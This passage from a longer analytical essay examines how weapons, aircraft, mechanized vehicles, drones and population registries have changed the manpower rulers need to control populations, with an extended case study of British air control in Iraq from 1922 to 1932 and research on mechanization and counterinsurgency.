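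Dictators and monarchs also raised conscript armies. Japan made service universal in 1873 but did not give all men the vote until 1925. The tsar had universal conscription for more than thirty years before he accepted an elected parliament. Hitler brought conscription back in 1935, two years after destroying German democracy, and Stalin's army was even larger. Defenders of Andreski can reply that the reward need not be a vote. In China in the 1940s, Communist soldiers fought while the party was redistributing landlords' land. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost every government gives its soldiers something.

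The timing does not settle the question either, because industry, literacy, trade unions and socialist parties were growing in the same decades as armies. Denmark and Sweden stayed neutral in the First World War and still extended the vote between 1915 and 1921. Within countries, some groups also gained far more from military service than others. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy argues that what matters is how far a group can convert its service into rights in civilian life, and that this varies between societies.

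Mass service probably strengthened demands for rights where people could already organise to make them, but a ruler who could punish people for refusing to serve did not have to grant those rights. It is also unclear whether conscription makes leaders slower to use force. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, calls the evidence for this "at best inconclusive".

### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

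In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon was expensive or hard to make tended towards despotism, while ordinary people had a chance when it was cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand-grenades as democratic ones. He thought an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but one that only three or four countries could build would make the strong stronger. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

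The musket only partly supports Orwell's argument. It was simple enough to make almost anywhere, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. But the flintlock musket was also the standard weapon of the eighteenth-century armies of Prussia, Russia and Austria, whose monarchs gave their soldiers no say in government. Hariri and Wingender point out in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that muskets worked best when large bodies of men fired them in volleys. Such an army needed taxes, officials and supply trains, so the advantage often went to whoever could organise one, usually a state.

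The Maxim gun fits Orwell's view of complex weapons as long as only one side has it. It helped Kitchener beat an army twice the size of his own. In 1914 both sides had machine guns, and defenders could stop attacks by larger forces. Governments responded with more artillery and more men, and their armies became the largest in history up to then. A weapon that replaces fifty riflemen in a colonial war may not reduce the number of soldiers a ruler needs against an equally armed enemy.

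The Kalashnikov is the hardest case for Orwell's rule. This Soviet assault rifle of the late 1940s is cheap and sturdy, and factories have made tens of millions. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports that an assault rifle costs the US government only about 2.5 times what a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century. Guerrillas on several continents have fought governments with Kalashnikovs, sometimes successfully, but the soldiers of most dictatorships have carried them too, and protesters usually have none. Orwell could answer that the rifle is no longer the dominant weapon once governments have tanks and helicopters, but that makes his rule hard to test, because one can always decide afterwards which weapon was dominant.

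Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tested the broader idea statistically. They recorded when each independent country acquired 29 kinds of weapon, from muskets to combat helicopters, and compared this with its chances of becoming a democracy between 1820 and 2010. At the same income per head, autocracies with better arms than the median autocracy were half as likely to democratise. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, the yearly chance was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed. If the yearly chances were 1% and 2.3%, for example, the chances over forty years would be about 33% and 61%. Sen, Maitra and Cameron, in *A comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis in several ways and found the main results largely robust.

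These results support Orwell's conclusion more than his reason for it. Modern weapons cost more apiece than muskets but do more damage per dollar and per soldier, so even a poor ruler can afford enough of them to frighten a crowd. The ruler still needs people willing to use them. In 2011 Syria's government used combat helicopters against protesters and stayed in power for another thirteen years. Egypt's army also sent tanks into Cairo that year but declined to fire on the crowds, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned within weeks.

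### Soldiers for war and enforcers at home

The army figures from Onorato and colleagues count only troops meant for use against foreign enemies. They leave out police, colonial troops and reserves, so they are not enforcer ratios. In 1918 France had over 150 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, more than seven times the ratio Britain later kept in Malaya, but the French soldiers' job was to fight Germany, not to control the French population.

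A mass army nevertheless requires enforcers at home to register conscripts, find those who hide and punish those who desert. In March 1793, five months before the levée en masse, an attempt to raise 300,000 men set off a revolt in the Vendée, in western France, that took an army to suppress. Using conscripts as enforcers is also risky, because they come from the population they would have to shoot at. In Petrograd in 1917, troops of the city's garrison, many of them recent conscripts, mutinied after officers ordered them to fire on crowds. The tsar had millions of men under arms, but too few would defend him, and he abdicated within days.

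Ending conscription therefore removed a danger for rulers as well as a source of labour. A volunteer force is smaller, and the government can choose whom to admit and pay them well enough that they fear losing the job. A government that no longer needs civilians as soldiers also has one less reason to win their consent, though it still needs their taxes and work. Andreski expected in 1954 that better transport and the growing superiority of armed forces over unarmed people would make holding down the whole world "fairly easy" (Liberty and Power, *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005), though Britain was doubling its police in Kenya at the time.

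The number of enforcers needed to control a hostile population changed much less. Britain used conscripts in Malaya in 1952 and only volunteers in Northern Ireland after 1969, yet it kept about 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants in both places. Guided missiles may have helped make mass armies obsolete, but they have little bearing on controlling a population. Hariri and Wingender left ballistic missiles out of their data because governments rarely use them against their own people.

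## British air control in Iraq, 1922–1932

In October 1922 Britain put the Royal Air Force (RAF) in command of the garrison of Iraq, which Britain had conquered from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. The RAF promised to keep order across the country mainly by bombing or threatening to bomb. This policy, known as air control, was an open attempt to replace soldiers with machines. Ministers had to answer for it in Parliament, so yearly figures survive for the units in Iraq and their cost.

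### The 1920 rising and the RAF's offer

Britain ruled Iraq under a League of Nations mandate that was supposed to end in independence. It had promised the Arabs self-government in 1918, but then brought in officials from India who ran the country as India was run. In the summer of 1920 Kurds and Arabs rebelled. The military historian James Corum, in *Air Control*, puts the garrison then at 60,200 men. Iraq had roughly three million inhabitants, so Britain already had about 20 enforcers per 1,000 people, the ratio it later kept in Malaya, but they did not prevent the rebellion.

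The rebels had about 131,000 armed men, though fewer than half of them had a usable rifle. Britain had to send nineteen more battalions, about 29,400 men, most of them Indian, before it could counterattack in August. By the end of the year it had crushed the rising, with 1,040 soldiers killed or missing and about £40 million spent. An estimated 8,450 rebels died.

The RAF had been a separate service only since April 1918, and the army and navy both wanted it back under their control. The RAF's chief, Hugh Trenchard, needed a role for it that would justify its independence. He found a model in British Somaliland, where Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, whom the British called the "Mad Mullah", had been fighting them on and off for twenty years. In January 1920 a handful of aircraft bombed his forts for several days. He abandoned them and within weeks had fled to Ethiopia. The campaign cost about £80,000.

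Trenchard's supporters made much of this and said less about the ground troops. After the first days, the RAF mostly flew in support of a force that included a camel corps, African and Indian infantry and tribal levies. *Desert Talons* (Rundquist 2009), a study by a US Air Force officer, reports General Hastings Ismay's view that it was this force that made Hassan flee, and that the airmen relied on people on the ground to tell them where his forts were.

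Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, called a conference in Cairo in March 1921 to find cheaper ways of holding the Middle East. Trenchard proposed policing Iraq with aircraft, armoured cars and a small number of troops. Horne's *The RAF in Command*, a British officer's sympathetic account, puts the cost of an army garrison at about £25 million a year and the RAF's offer at £5 million to £6 million.

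### Demand, warning, bombing, submission

Britain had long punished tribes on its frontiers with punitive expeditions. A column of soldiers marched to the main village, burned houses and crops, killed anyone who resisted and marched home. Air control replaced the column with aircraft. In its developed form it went roughly like this:

1. An officer on the ground found out which tribe had offended and where it lived. The RAF posted Special Service officers to the districts for this purpose.
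2. The government made a demand, such as an end to raiding or the surrender of rifles, and set a deadline.
3. If the tribe did not comply, aircraft dropped leaflets warning people to leave.
4. Aircraft bombed the edge of the village with small bombs, and later used larger ones close to the houses.
5. If the tribe still held out, the aircraft kept coming back. They scattered herds and dropped delayed-action bombs in the fields, so that people could neither farm nor go home. RAF planners called this an inverted blockade.
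6. The officers on the ground judged when the tribe had had enough, and the government accepted its submission.

John Salmond, the first RAF commander in Iraq, expected bombing to cause panic at first, then contempt once people saw how little it destroyed, and finally weariness. He wrote to Trenchard that aircraft could "knock the roofs of huts about and prevent their repair", a serious matter in winter. Bombing was meant to make daily life unbearable for as long as necessary, at very little risk to the crews.

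Early statements of the policy were much harsher. In 1921 an RAF officer, J. A. Chamier, recommended relentless attacks, day and night, on houses, inhabitants, crops and cattle, so that a threat would be enough in future. Arthur Harris, who commanded a squadron in Iraq and later ran Britain's bombing of Germany, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. After troops killed some 400 unarmed people at Amritsar in India in 1919, Britain had by 1924 told its forces to use no more violence than necessary. Complaints in Parliament grew, and the RAF rewrote its guidance to stress warnings and damage to property. Officers in the field often preferred to bomb without warning, and on India's North-West Frontier they frequently did.

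Aircraft took over the tasks of reaching a distant village and overpowering it. If the method worked, the tribe came in and submitted on its own, so nobody had to guard the village afterwards. People still had to find out who was responsible for an offence and decide how to respond. The historian Priya Satia argues in *Drones* (2014) that air control depended heavily on the Special Service officers, who travelled among the tribes and sometimes enjoyed the hospitality of villages they were mapping for the bombers.

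The British also used bombing to collect taxes. Corum writes that in several early cases the RAF bombed tribes that refused to pay, that the high commissioner defended this because he regarded non-payment as defiance of the government, and that payment then became satisfactory. In November 1922, a colonial minister told Parliament that the suggestion that bombing was used to collect taxes had no foundation, and that aircraft attacked only in reply to open and armed defiance or attacks on police (Hansard 1922). The colonial secretary, James Thomas, repeated the denial in 1924. He also said that London had sent the high commissioner explicit instructions on the subject in February 1923 (Hansard 1924), which suggests that someone there was worried. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to if officials in Baghdad counted refusal to pay as defiance, though the ministers' wording hid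 this from Parliament.

### Who was left on the ground

The RAF began air control in Iraq with eight squadrons and four companies of armoured cars. In March 1924 William Leach, a junior air minister, told Parliament that the squadrons had allowed Britain to cut its ground troops there from nine battalions to four in nine months (Hansard 1924). His figures left out the levies, who were local auxiliaries under British officers. Hansard's *Iraq armed forces cost* includes the levies and Indian troops, and counts the new Iraqi army separately.

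| 1 April | RAF squadrons | Infantry battalions (British, Indian, levies) | Iraqi army battalions | Cost to Britain that financial year | Cost to Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 5 | 43 | not given | £20.7m | £0.4m |
| 1922 | 8 | 15 | 3 | £7.2m | £0.5m |
| 1923 | 8 | 13 | 3 | £5.7m | £0.4m |
| 1924 | 8 | 8 | 4 | £4.4m | £0.7m |
| 1925 | 8 | 8 | 6 | £4.0m | £1.1m |
| 1926 | 8 | 8 | 6 | £3.4m | £0.9m |
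| 1927 | 5 | 5 | 7 | £2.1m | £1.1m |
| 1929 | 5 | 2 | 7 | not given | not given |

Britain withdrew 28 of its 43 infantry battalions in Iraq in the year to April 1922, six months before the RAF took command. Many of the 43 were there because of the 1920 rising and would probably have gone home anyway, though supporters of air control can fairly argue that Britain risked the withdrawal only because it had already decided on the new policy and sent three more squadrons.

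From April 1922 to April 1929, the number of battalions on the British side fell from 15 to 2, while the Iraqi army grew from 3 battalions to 7. Iraqi soldiers therefore replaced about four of the thirteen battalions that left, and the combined total fell by nine. Aircraft explain only part of that reduction. Britain, Iraq and Turkey settled the northern border by treaty in 1926, which removed the threat of a Turkish invasion, and the RAF then cut its own squadrons from eight to five.

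Counting battalions misses most of the people involved. On 1 June 1922, according to Hansard (1922), the garrison had 7,776 fighting troops, of whom 2,210 were British and the rest Indian. It also had about 4,100 staff and administrative troops and 7,107 Indian labourers and other followers, or about fourteen support personnel for every ten fighting men. Corum adds some 15,000 local levies and police. Without the labourers and the RAF's own men, the total is around 27,000 enforcers, or 9 per 1,000 inhabitants, less than half the ratio of early 1920. Later totals are hard to find, partly because in July 1924 the colonial secretary refused to give Parliament any, saying it would be "contrary to public policy" (Hansard (1924)).

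By these figures, air control greatly reduced the labour needed to hold Iraq, and reduced British labour even more. In November 1922 the levies numbered about 4,800, with fewer than a hundred British officers and NCOs. The levies, who garrisoned the north, were Arabs, Kurds and Assyrians, a Christian minority. According to assyrianlevies.info, their orders after the Cairo Conference were "to relieve British and Indian troops". Some Arab levies had deserted in 1920 under pressure from their countrymen, and by 1928 the force was entirely Assyrian. As in Kenya and the Gold Coast, Britain ended up with enforcers who had little in common with the people they controlled.

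Relying on auxiliaries had its own dangers. In May 1924 Assyrian levies in Kirkuk quarrelled with Muslim townspeople and, according to Military Wiki's *RAF Iraq Command*, ran amok. The RAF could not bomb its own auxiliaries in the middle of a town, so it flew in two platoons of British infantry, and more the next day, who restored order. Aircraft helped a great deal at Kirkuk by carrying a small number of soldiers whom Britain trusted.

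The aircrews were also few, and all of them were British. Air Commodore Lionel Charlton, the RAF's chief staff officer in Iraq, objected to the bombing of villages and gave up his post, but the RAF kept bombing them. That would have been harder if a whole regiment had objected.

### What Britain saved and who paid instead

Britain's annual spending on its forces in Iraq fell by £18.6 million, or 90%, between 1921–22 and 1927–28. Nearly three quarters of that fall had come by the end of 1922–23, when the RAF had been in command for only six months. From 1923–24, the RAF's first full year in command, to 1927–28, Britain's annual spending fell by £3.6 million and Iraq's own military spending rose by almost a fifth of that amount. The share of the saving that moved to Iraqi taxpayers looks smaller if measured from 1921–22, when Iraq's increase of £0.7 million equals only 4% of Britain's saving,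 because that period includes the large early cuts. By 1927–28 Iraq was paying a third of the two countries' combined spending.

Higher RAF spending offset part of the army's saving. Hansard (1926) records that army spending on Iraq fell from £19.3 million in 1921–22 to £0.5 million in 1923–24, while the RAF's rose from £1.3 million to £3.6 million, partly because the RAF took over bills for British and Indian army personnel. The army's accounts alone therefore overstate the saving by about £2.2 million a year.

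How much India paid is less clear. The official figures do not support very well Corum's argument that Britain got a bargain because India's military budget paid for the Indian troops. Britain's costs in the table include spending on Indian troops, and an India Office minister told Parliament that in 1918–21 India had paid only what the same troops would have cost it at home (Hansard, 1924). India certainly supplied men. Six Indian battalions were still in Iraq in the summer of 1923, and Britain kept at least a brigade of Indian troops there until the 1930s.

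### How well it worked

Air control could work quickly against small groups with something to lose. In Aden, on the southern coast of Arabia, the British used two aircraft against two tribes that had been robbing traders, and both tribes surrendered the next day. In 1933 the mere threat of bombing persuaded Yemeni raiders to return stolen livestock and hostages. In southern Iraq, Sheikh Salim al-Khayyun gave himself up after the RAF bombed his house, according to the RAF commander's *Iraq Command Report April, 1924-November, 1926* (Higgins, 1926).

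Bombing was inaccurate. In November 1928 the RAF dropped 182 bombs on tribesmen on India's North-West Frontier, and 102 of them missed the target villages. In a campaign there in March 1932, only half the bombs fell inside the villages. Many aircraft had no bombsight, and valleys looked alike from 7,000 feet, so crews sometimes attacked friendly villages. Crews also used their own judgment about whom to bomb. One officer, who had orders to bomb any gathering of ten or more, recalled deciding that nine people were enough.

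Nobody knows how many people the bombing killed. In the year to March 1923 the RAF carried out nine punitive air expeditions in Iraq and Kurdistan, and the air minister could give no figures for deaths among the tribes (Hansard (1923)). In July 1924 Leach said that the RAF had bombed on five occasions in five months and had received no reports of casualties. George Lansbury, a Labour MP, pointed out that only the airmen had been there to know (Hansard (1924)). A week later Leach admitted that he could not say how many buildings the bombs had destroyed, and Lansbury asked how he could then know that nobody had been hurt. Satia writes that a hundred casualties in one operation were not unusual.

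Sheikh Mahmud, a Kurdish leader, was the hardest test of air control. Britain had brought him back from exile to govern southern Kurdistan, and in 1923 he turned against it. The RAF dropped an ultimatum, then delayed-action bombs outside his capital, Sulaimaniya, and then bombed his headquarters. Months of bombing did not noticeably affect his followers' morale. They camouflaged their camps, moved at night and lit smoke signals when aircraft approached. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1923* describes how the RAF flew 280 Sikh soldiers to Kirkuk that April and a ground column occupied Sulaimaniya in May. Mahmud fled but came back within months. Driving him into exile took three years of combined air and ground operations, in which aircraft mainly scouted for the columns and supported them once they had cornered the rebels.

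When Mahmud rose again in 1930, the Iraqi army sent two mounted columns after him, and Britain forbade the bombing of villages because bombing them would win him support. Britain assembled three battalions, artillery and 200 police against another Kurdish sheikh in 1931–32. Corum concludes that air power alone put down none of the serious rebellions in Iraq. The French had a similar experience in Syria, where their commander asked for more squadrons so that he could send soldiers home, and then needed 30,000 troops to fight the Druze revolt of 1925.

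On the North-West Frontier, aircraft largely replaced punitive columns, but bombing seldom stopped a tribe's raids for more than a year or so. Senior British officials in India also worried that bombing whole villages for the actions of a few bandits would make the frontier tribes hate the British more.

The army refused to try air control during the Arab revolt in Palestine in 1936–39. Harris, by then commanding the RAF there, proposed dropping a large bomb on every village that "speaks out of turn". Rebel numbers grew from about 5,000 to 15,000 by 1938. Much of the fighting was in towns, and foreign newspapers could easily have reported a bomb on the wrong village. The army sent thousands of soldiers instead, and confined the RAF largely to tasks such as protecting convoys. Corum credits the end of the revolt to a political deal that limited Jewish immigration.

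### Defenders, critics and the RAF's own story

Horne argues that air control did what Britain asked of it. Enemy action killed fourteen aircrew in about ten years, while Britain had lost over a thousand soldiers in a few months during the 1920 rising. The comparison understates losses under air control because it leaves out soldiers and levies who died in ground columns, but British deaths certainly fell a great deal. Horne also argues that aircraft caused less resentment than a column of soldiers, especially when the RAF afterwards flew in doctors. Critics complain that bombing left the causes of revolt untouched, but Horne replies that Britain wanted to administer Iraq cheaply and had never asked the RAF to settle its ethnic conflicts.

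David Omissi, whose *Air Power and Colonial Control* (1990) is the standard history, agrees about the result, writing that by 1925 air control had "successfully maintained British influence in Iraq" without the expense of an army garrison (quoted in MERIP's 1992 review of the book, *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control*). He also documents how indiscriminate the method was. Corum objects mainly to the idea that aircraft did it alone. He thinks they could handle banditry and minor trouble, and were otherwise a good force multiplier for troops.

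Satia focuses on how air control produced obedience. When critics attacked the RAF's accuracy, she writes, the Air Ministry replied that precision mattered little because a villager who saw an aeroplane believed that its occupant was "actually looking at him". Tribes also could not tell a scouting flight from a bombing raid. A few squadrons could therefore frighten far more people than they could watch, which may explain a good part of the reduction in manpower. In her account, British officials found this method easy to accept because they saw Iraq as a land of mirage and exaggeration, where they could dismiss reports of civilian deaths and believe that the tribes did not much mind dying.

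Her account and Corum's conflict less than they seem to. Fear of aircraft could keep scattered tribes quiet for months but fail completely against Kurds who wanted their own state and had learned to live with bombing.

The RAF's version nevertheless became the accepted one. The policy was cheap at a time when Britain was desperate to spend less, so politicians had little reason to question it. Critics in the army and the colonial governments mostly wrote to each other, while RAF officers and their allies in the press published their views. The government restricted travel to Iraq and censored press reports, and villagers had no way to complain to Parliament. By the 1930s RAF writers were playing down the army's part, and one history from 1945 left it out. The Otago Daily Times (1929) in New Zealand told its readers that Britain was saving at least £18 million a year by substituting aircraft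 for infantry. That figure is close to the real fall in spending, but the paper credited aircraft with all of it and did not mention the Iraqi army.

### American revivals

In 1948 an American colonel, Raymond Sleeper, began a study of whether air control could coerce the Soviet Union. More than a hundred officers and students were working on it by 1953, but nothing came of their reports. Interest in air control returned in the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States wanted to intervene abroad without sending many troops. The political scientist Robert Pape cited the Turkish withdrawal from Iraq's border in 1924 as a success for air power. Corum replied that Britain had also sent two brigades to the area.

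The idea of air control returned to Iraq after the American invasion in 2003. Armed drones can watch a place for much longer than a 1920s bomber could and hit it far more accurately, but Satia found that nearly two hundred people supported each drone patrol. In 2009 Rundquist proposed using air power to make up for the American brigades then leaving Iraq. His plan assumed that Iraqis would do most of the work on the ground, and by his figures the United States and its allies had trained about 533,000 Iraqi soldiers, police and border guards. In a country of some 30 million people, that was about 18 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants.

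## Mechanized armies against insurgents

While the RAF was trying to hold Iraq from the air, armies were also replacing men with machines. Mechanization is the degree to which an army moves and fights in vehicles, and researchers usually measure it in soldiers per vehicle. A mechanized army moves faster than one on foot and can cover more ground with the same number of men. Even so, states have become much worse at putting down rebels since the nineteenth century.

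*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, all guerrilla wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers defeated the rebels in nearly 81% of their cases before the First World War and in 40% afterwards. The win rate of other states fell from 80% to 33%. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline mainly to mechanization.

### How vehicles cut soldiers off from civilians

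Armies that lived off the land had to buy, requisition or steal food from villagers, so their soldiers dealt with local people constantly. These armies were often brutal, but they learned who held power locally, which families were feuding and who might work for them.

A modern army can't get tank fuel or spare parts from a village. Its supplies come from home, so it lives on large, isolated bases and drives out on patrol. It also has fewer soldiers available for foot patrols. An American M1A2 tank needs a crew of four and other soldiers to maintain it, and when a patrol dismounts, some of its members must stay to guard the vehicles.

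Vehicles help an army reach and overpower people but, on this account, make it harder to tell insurgents from the civilians they live among, which researchers call the identification problem. An army that cannot tell them apart punishes many harmless people. Villagers who are as likely to suffer for doing nothing as for helping the rebels have little reason to stay neutral, and the rebels may offer better protection.

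Railways may have started the process. States used them in 22 of the 119 wars fought before armies mechanized, and did somewhat worse in those wars than in the others, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Railways let governments move their garrisons quickly, but also gave soldiers less reason to go into the villages.

### The size of the effect

Lyall and Wilson divided the number of soldiers in each state's army by its number of tanks and other armoured vehicles, leaving out trucks. They used figures from the year before each war, so the war could not affect them. They sorted 167 wars fought since 1918 into four groups of roughly equal size. The least mechanized armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized had between 11 and 108.

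With other things equal, governments in the most mechanized group had an estimated chance of winning about 50% lower than those in the least mechanized group, so a 40% chance would become about 20%. For wars since 1945, the estimated cut was 61%. The margins of error are wide, running from 7% to 89% for the 50% estimate and past 100%, the largest possible cut, for the 61% estimate. Other factors mattered at least as much. A government's chance of winning fell by 87% when rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country, and by 59% when the government was a foreign occupier.

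More mechanized armies still did worse against insurgents when Lyall and Wilson allowed for the decade in which each war began. This is their best evidence, because it compares armies that fought at about the same time, when rebels everywhere had access to similar weapons and ideas.

Their figures for helicopters are more dramatic but weaker evidence. Since 1945, states have won 4 of the 32 wars in which they used more than 25 helicopters, and 41 of the other 103. But governments decide how many helicopters to send once they know how badly a war is going, so they probably sent the most to the hardest wars.

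### Two American divisions in Iraq

National statistics can't show whether soldiers in vehicles learn less, so Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Air Assault Division was mostly light infantry, and the 4th Infantry Division was the most mechanized unit in the US Army.

| | 101st Air Assault | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
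| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Vehicles | 296 | 1,690 |
| Inhabitants of its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Patrols a day | 200–250 | 169 |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th Infantry covers a task force of 35,000 that included the division, so the 101st ran more than twice as many patrols per soldier. Most of the 101st's patrols were on foot, and between 40 and 90 a day went out with Iraqi forces, who knew the language. Its soldiers also handed out the number of an anonymous tip line. The 101st received no tips in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January 2004.

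The 4th Infantry mostly patrolled in armoured vehicles and tried to impress Iraqis with shows of force. It arrested nearly 10,000 people, more than any other division in Iraq. The Army's inspector general found that it was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. It also had the highest known rate of insurgent attacks of any American division. The 101st had about five attacks a day. A river ran through the town of Sharqat, and each division was responsible for one bank. The mayor asked the Americans to put the whole town under the 101st, but they refused.

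The comparison is suggestive, as Lyall and Wilson say, but it has weaknesses. The 4th Infantry held Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where many people had lost power and jobs when he fell, while much of the 101st's area was Kurdish, and the Kurds had fought against Saddam. Wilson had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans. The study's internal records come from the 101st, and its other main source is a survey of 25 soldiers and marines.

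Soldiers also die on foot patrols. The 101st lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th Infantry, and governments usually respond to losses by adding armour. Government Executive's *Costly Protection* (2007) describes the American military rushing thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and replacing exposed gunners with remote-controlled guns, which protected the soldiers but put them further from the people on the street.

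### Did politics change more than armies?

The strongest alternative explanation is that the political conditions of these wars changed. MacDonald (2013) argues in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* that colonial powers won in the nineteenth century because they had strong political will at home, little interference from other powers, plenty of local collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles. In the twentieth century, he argues, the public lost interest, hostile superpowers got involved and collaborators became scarce. Kenya and Nyasaland in the 1950s fit this account well, because in both colonies Britain needed far more enforcers once the Africans it relied on lost their authority or became targets.

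MacDonald's argument explains the contrast between the two centuries at least as well as mechanization does, but it is weaker at explaining why more mechanized armies did worse within the same decade. Both explanations could be right, since an army that loses its collaborators needs its own soldiers to gather information, and this happened when soldiers had moved into vehicles, where gathering it is harder.

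The measured decline in government victories also depends on how victory is defined. Lyall and Wilson count a win only if the government destroyed the rebels or ended the war without political concessions. In Colombia, the M-19 guerrillas disarmed in return for becoming a political party, which counts as a draw and therefore lowers the government win rate. Draws have become more common since the 1960s, so part of the decline comes from governments making deals that many of them may have preferred to fighting on. Findings also depend on how wars are classified. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, sorted civil wars by how the two sides fought and found that governments tended to win the irregular ones, in which weak rebels avoid open battle.

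States also don't mechanize at random. Lyall and Wilson think most copied the great powers, and they found no correlation between mechanization and a state's power or type of government. But *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) treats population, income and type of government as known causes of mechanization, citing *The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders 2010) among others. The Cold War may also have distorted the results. The superpowers gave tanks to their clients and weapons to rebels fighting the other side's clients, so heavily mechanized governments often faced rebels with a powerful patron. Lyall and Wilson accounted for foreign support, but only on a scale of zero to two, which scores a few crates of rifles the same as the missiles that the United States sent to Afghan rebels.

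### Later tests of the argument

Researchers have since tested the theory on outcomes other than victory. *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Caverley and Sechser, 2017) found that civil wars last longer when the government's army is more mechanized. Caverley and Sechser argue that such an army must either strike indiscriminately and lose support or leave the rebels largely alone. If they are right, vehicles may not save labour even when they reduce the size of the force. For example, an army of 50,000 that wins in four years uses 200,000 soldier-years, while a mechanized army of 30,000 that takes ten years uses 300,000.

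Mehrl found no clear link between how mechanized a government's army was and civilian deaths between 1989 and 2016, either from deliberate killings by the government or from combat. A link would be expected if soldiers in vehicles couldn't tell insurgents from civilians. He followed each pair of government and rebel group over time, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same in a conflict, such as terrain. But rebels killed more civilians when the government had more armoured vehicles. An increase from none to about five vehicles per 100 soldiers was associated with 190 to 590 more civilians killed by rebels, depending on the method.

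Mehrl argues that vehicles make an army better at fighting but worse at gathering information, and that the two effects roughly cancel out in how it treats civilians. He adds that rebels who are losing on the battlefield get less voluntary help from civilians and turn to force. His result counts against the simplest version of Lyall and Wilson's argument, but it doesn't rule out an effect on government violence. The margins of error are wide, and armies mechanize slowly, so there is little change within each conflict to measure.

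In *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, Van Wie and Walden (2023) matched American and British battalions in Iraq to districts, month by month, from 2004 to 2008, and found that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. Their explanation, which they call armoured restraint, is that a soldier on foot who comes under fire has to shoot back at once at wherever the shots seem to come from, and may call in artillery. A crew behind armour can wait while its commander checks the target, and its stabilised gun is more accurate.

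This is better evidence on firefights than national statistics, because it compares units in the same war. It contradicts the finding about the 4th Infantry less than it seems to, because a tank crew may be careful about whom it shoots and still not know who is planting bombs.

The same two researchers also studied the city of Ramadi, which Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, considers their most prominent case. When an American armoured brigade arrived there in 2006, insurgents held most of the city and made close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to drive them out, then set up twelve outposts around the city and sent more soldiers out on foot. Attacks fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie concludes that how commanders use their units matters more than how many vehicles they have. Ramadi supports that, but the brigade also had help from local tribal leaders, who turned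 against al-Qaeda in the autumn of 2006 and sent their men into the police.

### Drones and the identification problem

Armed drones seem to offer a way around the trade-off because they can watch a house for most of a day without putting a soldier at risk, but their footage may not show who someone is. In north-west Pakistan, American drones made it dangerous for militants to gather, travel or use a telephone. But on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, the US military followed a white car around Kabul by drone for about eight hours, decided that its driver was preparing a bombing, and killed him and nine others, seven of them children. His neighbours or employer could have told the military that he worked for an American aid organisation.

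The mistake shows that operators can watch hours of video and still not know who they are looking at, though a single case can't show how often drones hit the wrong people. Each drone patrol still needs a large support staff, most of whom work far from the area it patrols. A drone force also needs somebody who knows the local people, as the RAF needed its Special Service officers in the 1920s, though some governments can now also identify people with cameras and facial recognition.

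### What this means for manpower

The 101st had about 3 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, far fewer than the 20 that Britain kept in Malaya. By most measures it did better than a neighbouring unit with more soldiers per inhabitant and almost six times as many vehicles, so what soldiers did mattered a good deal, as well as how many there were. Lyall and Wilson recommend more infantry, better language training and bases among the population. An army that follows this advice uses more soldiers and less equipment, and accepts that more of its soldiers will die.

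Hazelton (2021) disputes the view that governments win these wars by earning the population's trust. In *Bullets Not Ballots*, she re-examined five famous government successes, including Malaya, and concluded that the governments won through brutal repression and bribery, not good government. Even by her account, governments need local knowledge, because they can't buy off a rebel's allies without knowing who they are.

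The people who have that knowledge can also stop sharing it. Officers of the 101st noticed that Iraqis gave them less information as the division's departure approached, because the Iraqis did not yet trust the unit replacing it. In November 2004, about nine months after the 101st left, insurgents attacked police stations across Mosul, the largest city in the area the division had controlled, and most of the city's police deserted.

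## Population registries and punch cards in Nazi-occupied Europe

A written register makes a ruler less dependent on local informants, because a stranger can use it even after the neighbours stop talking. In 1884 American officials counted the inhabitants of the San Carlos Indian reservation in Arizona, gave them numbered brass tags and recorded the names and numbers in books. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, retell an officer's story about men who had poached deer. Another officer lined up their band, walked along the line looking only at the tags, and picked out the culprits.

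A population registry records the current address of every inhabitant of a country, so the police can search cards instead of going door to door. Suppose they want to find 1,000 families scattered among a city's 100,000 homes. At ten minutes a visit, knocking on every door would take nearly 17,000 hours, and the families would hear about the search on the first morning. A clerk who can look through 200 cards an hour would find the addresses in 500 hours, and the visits would then take fewer than 170.

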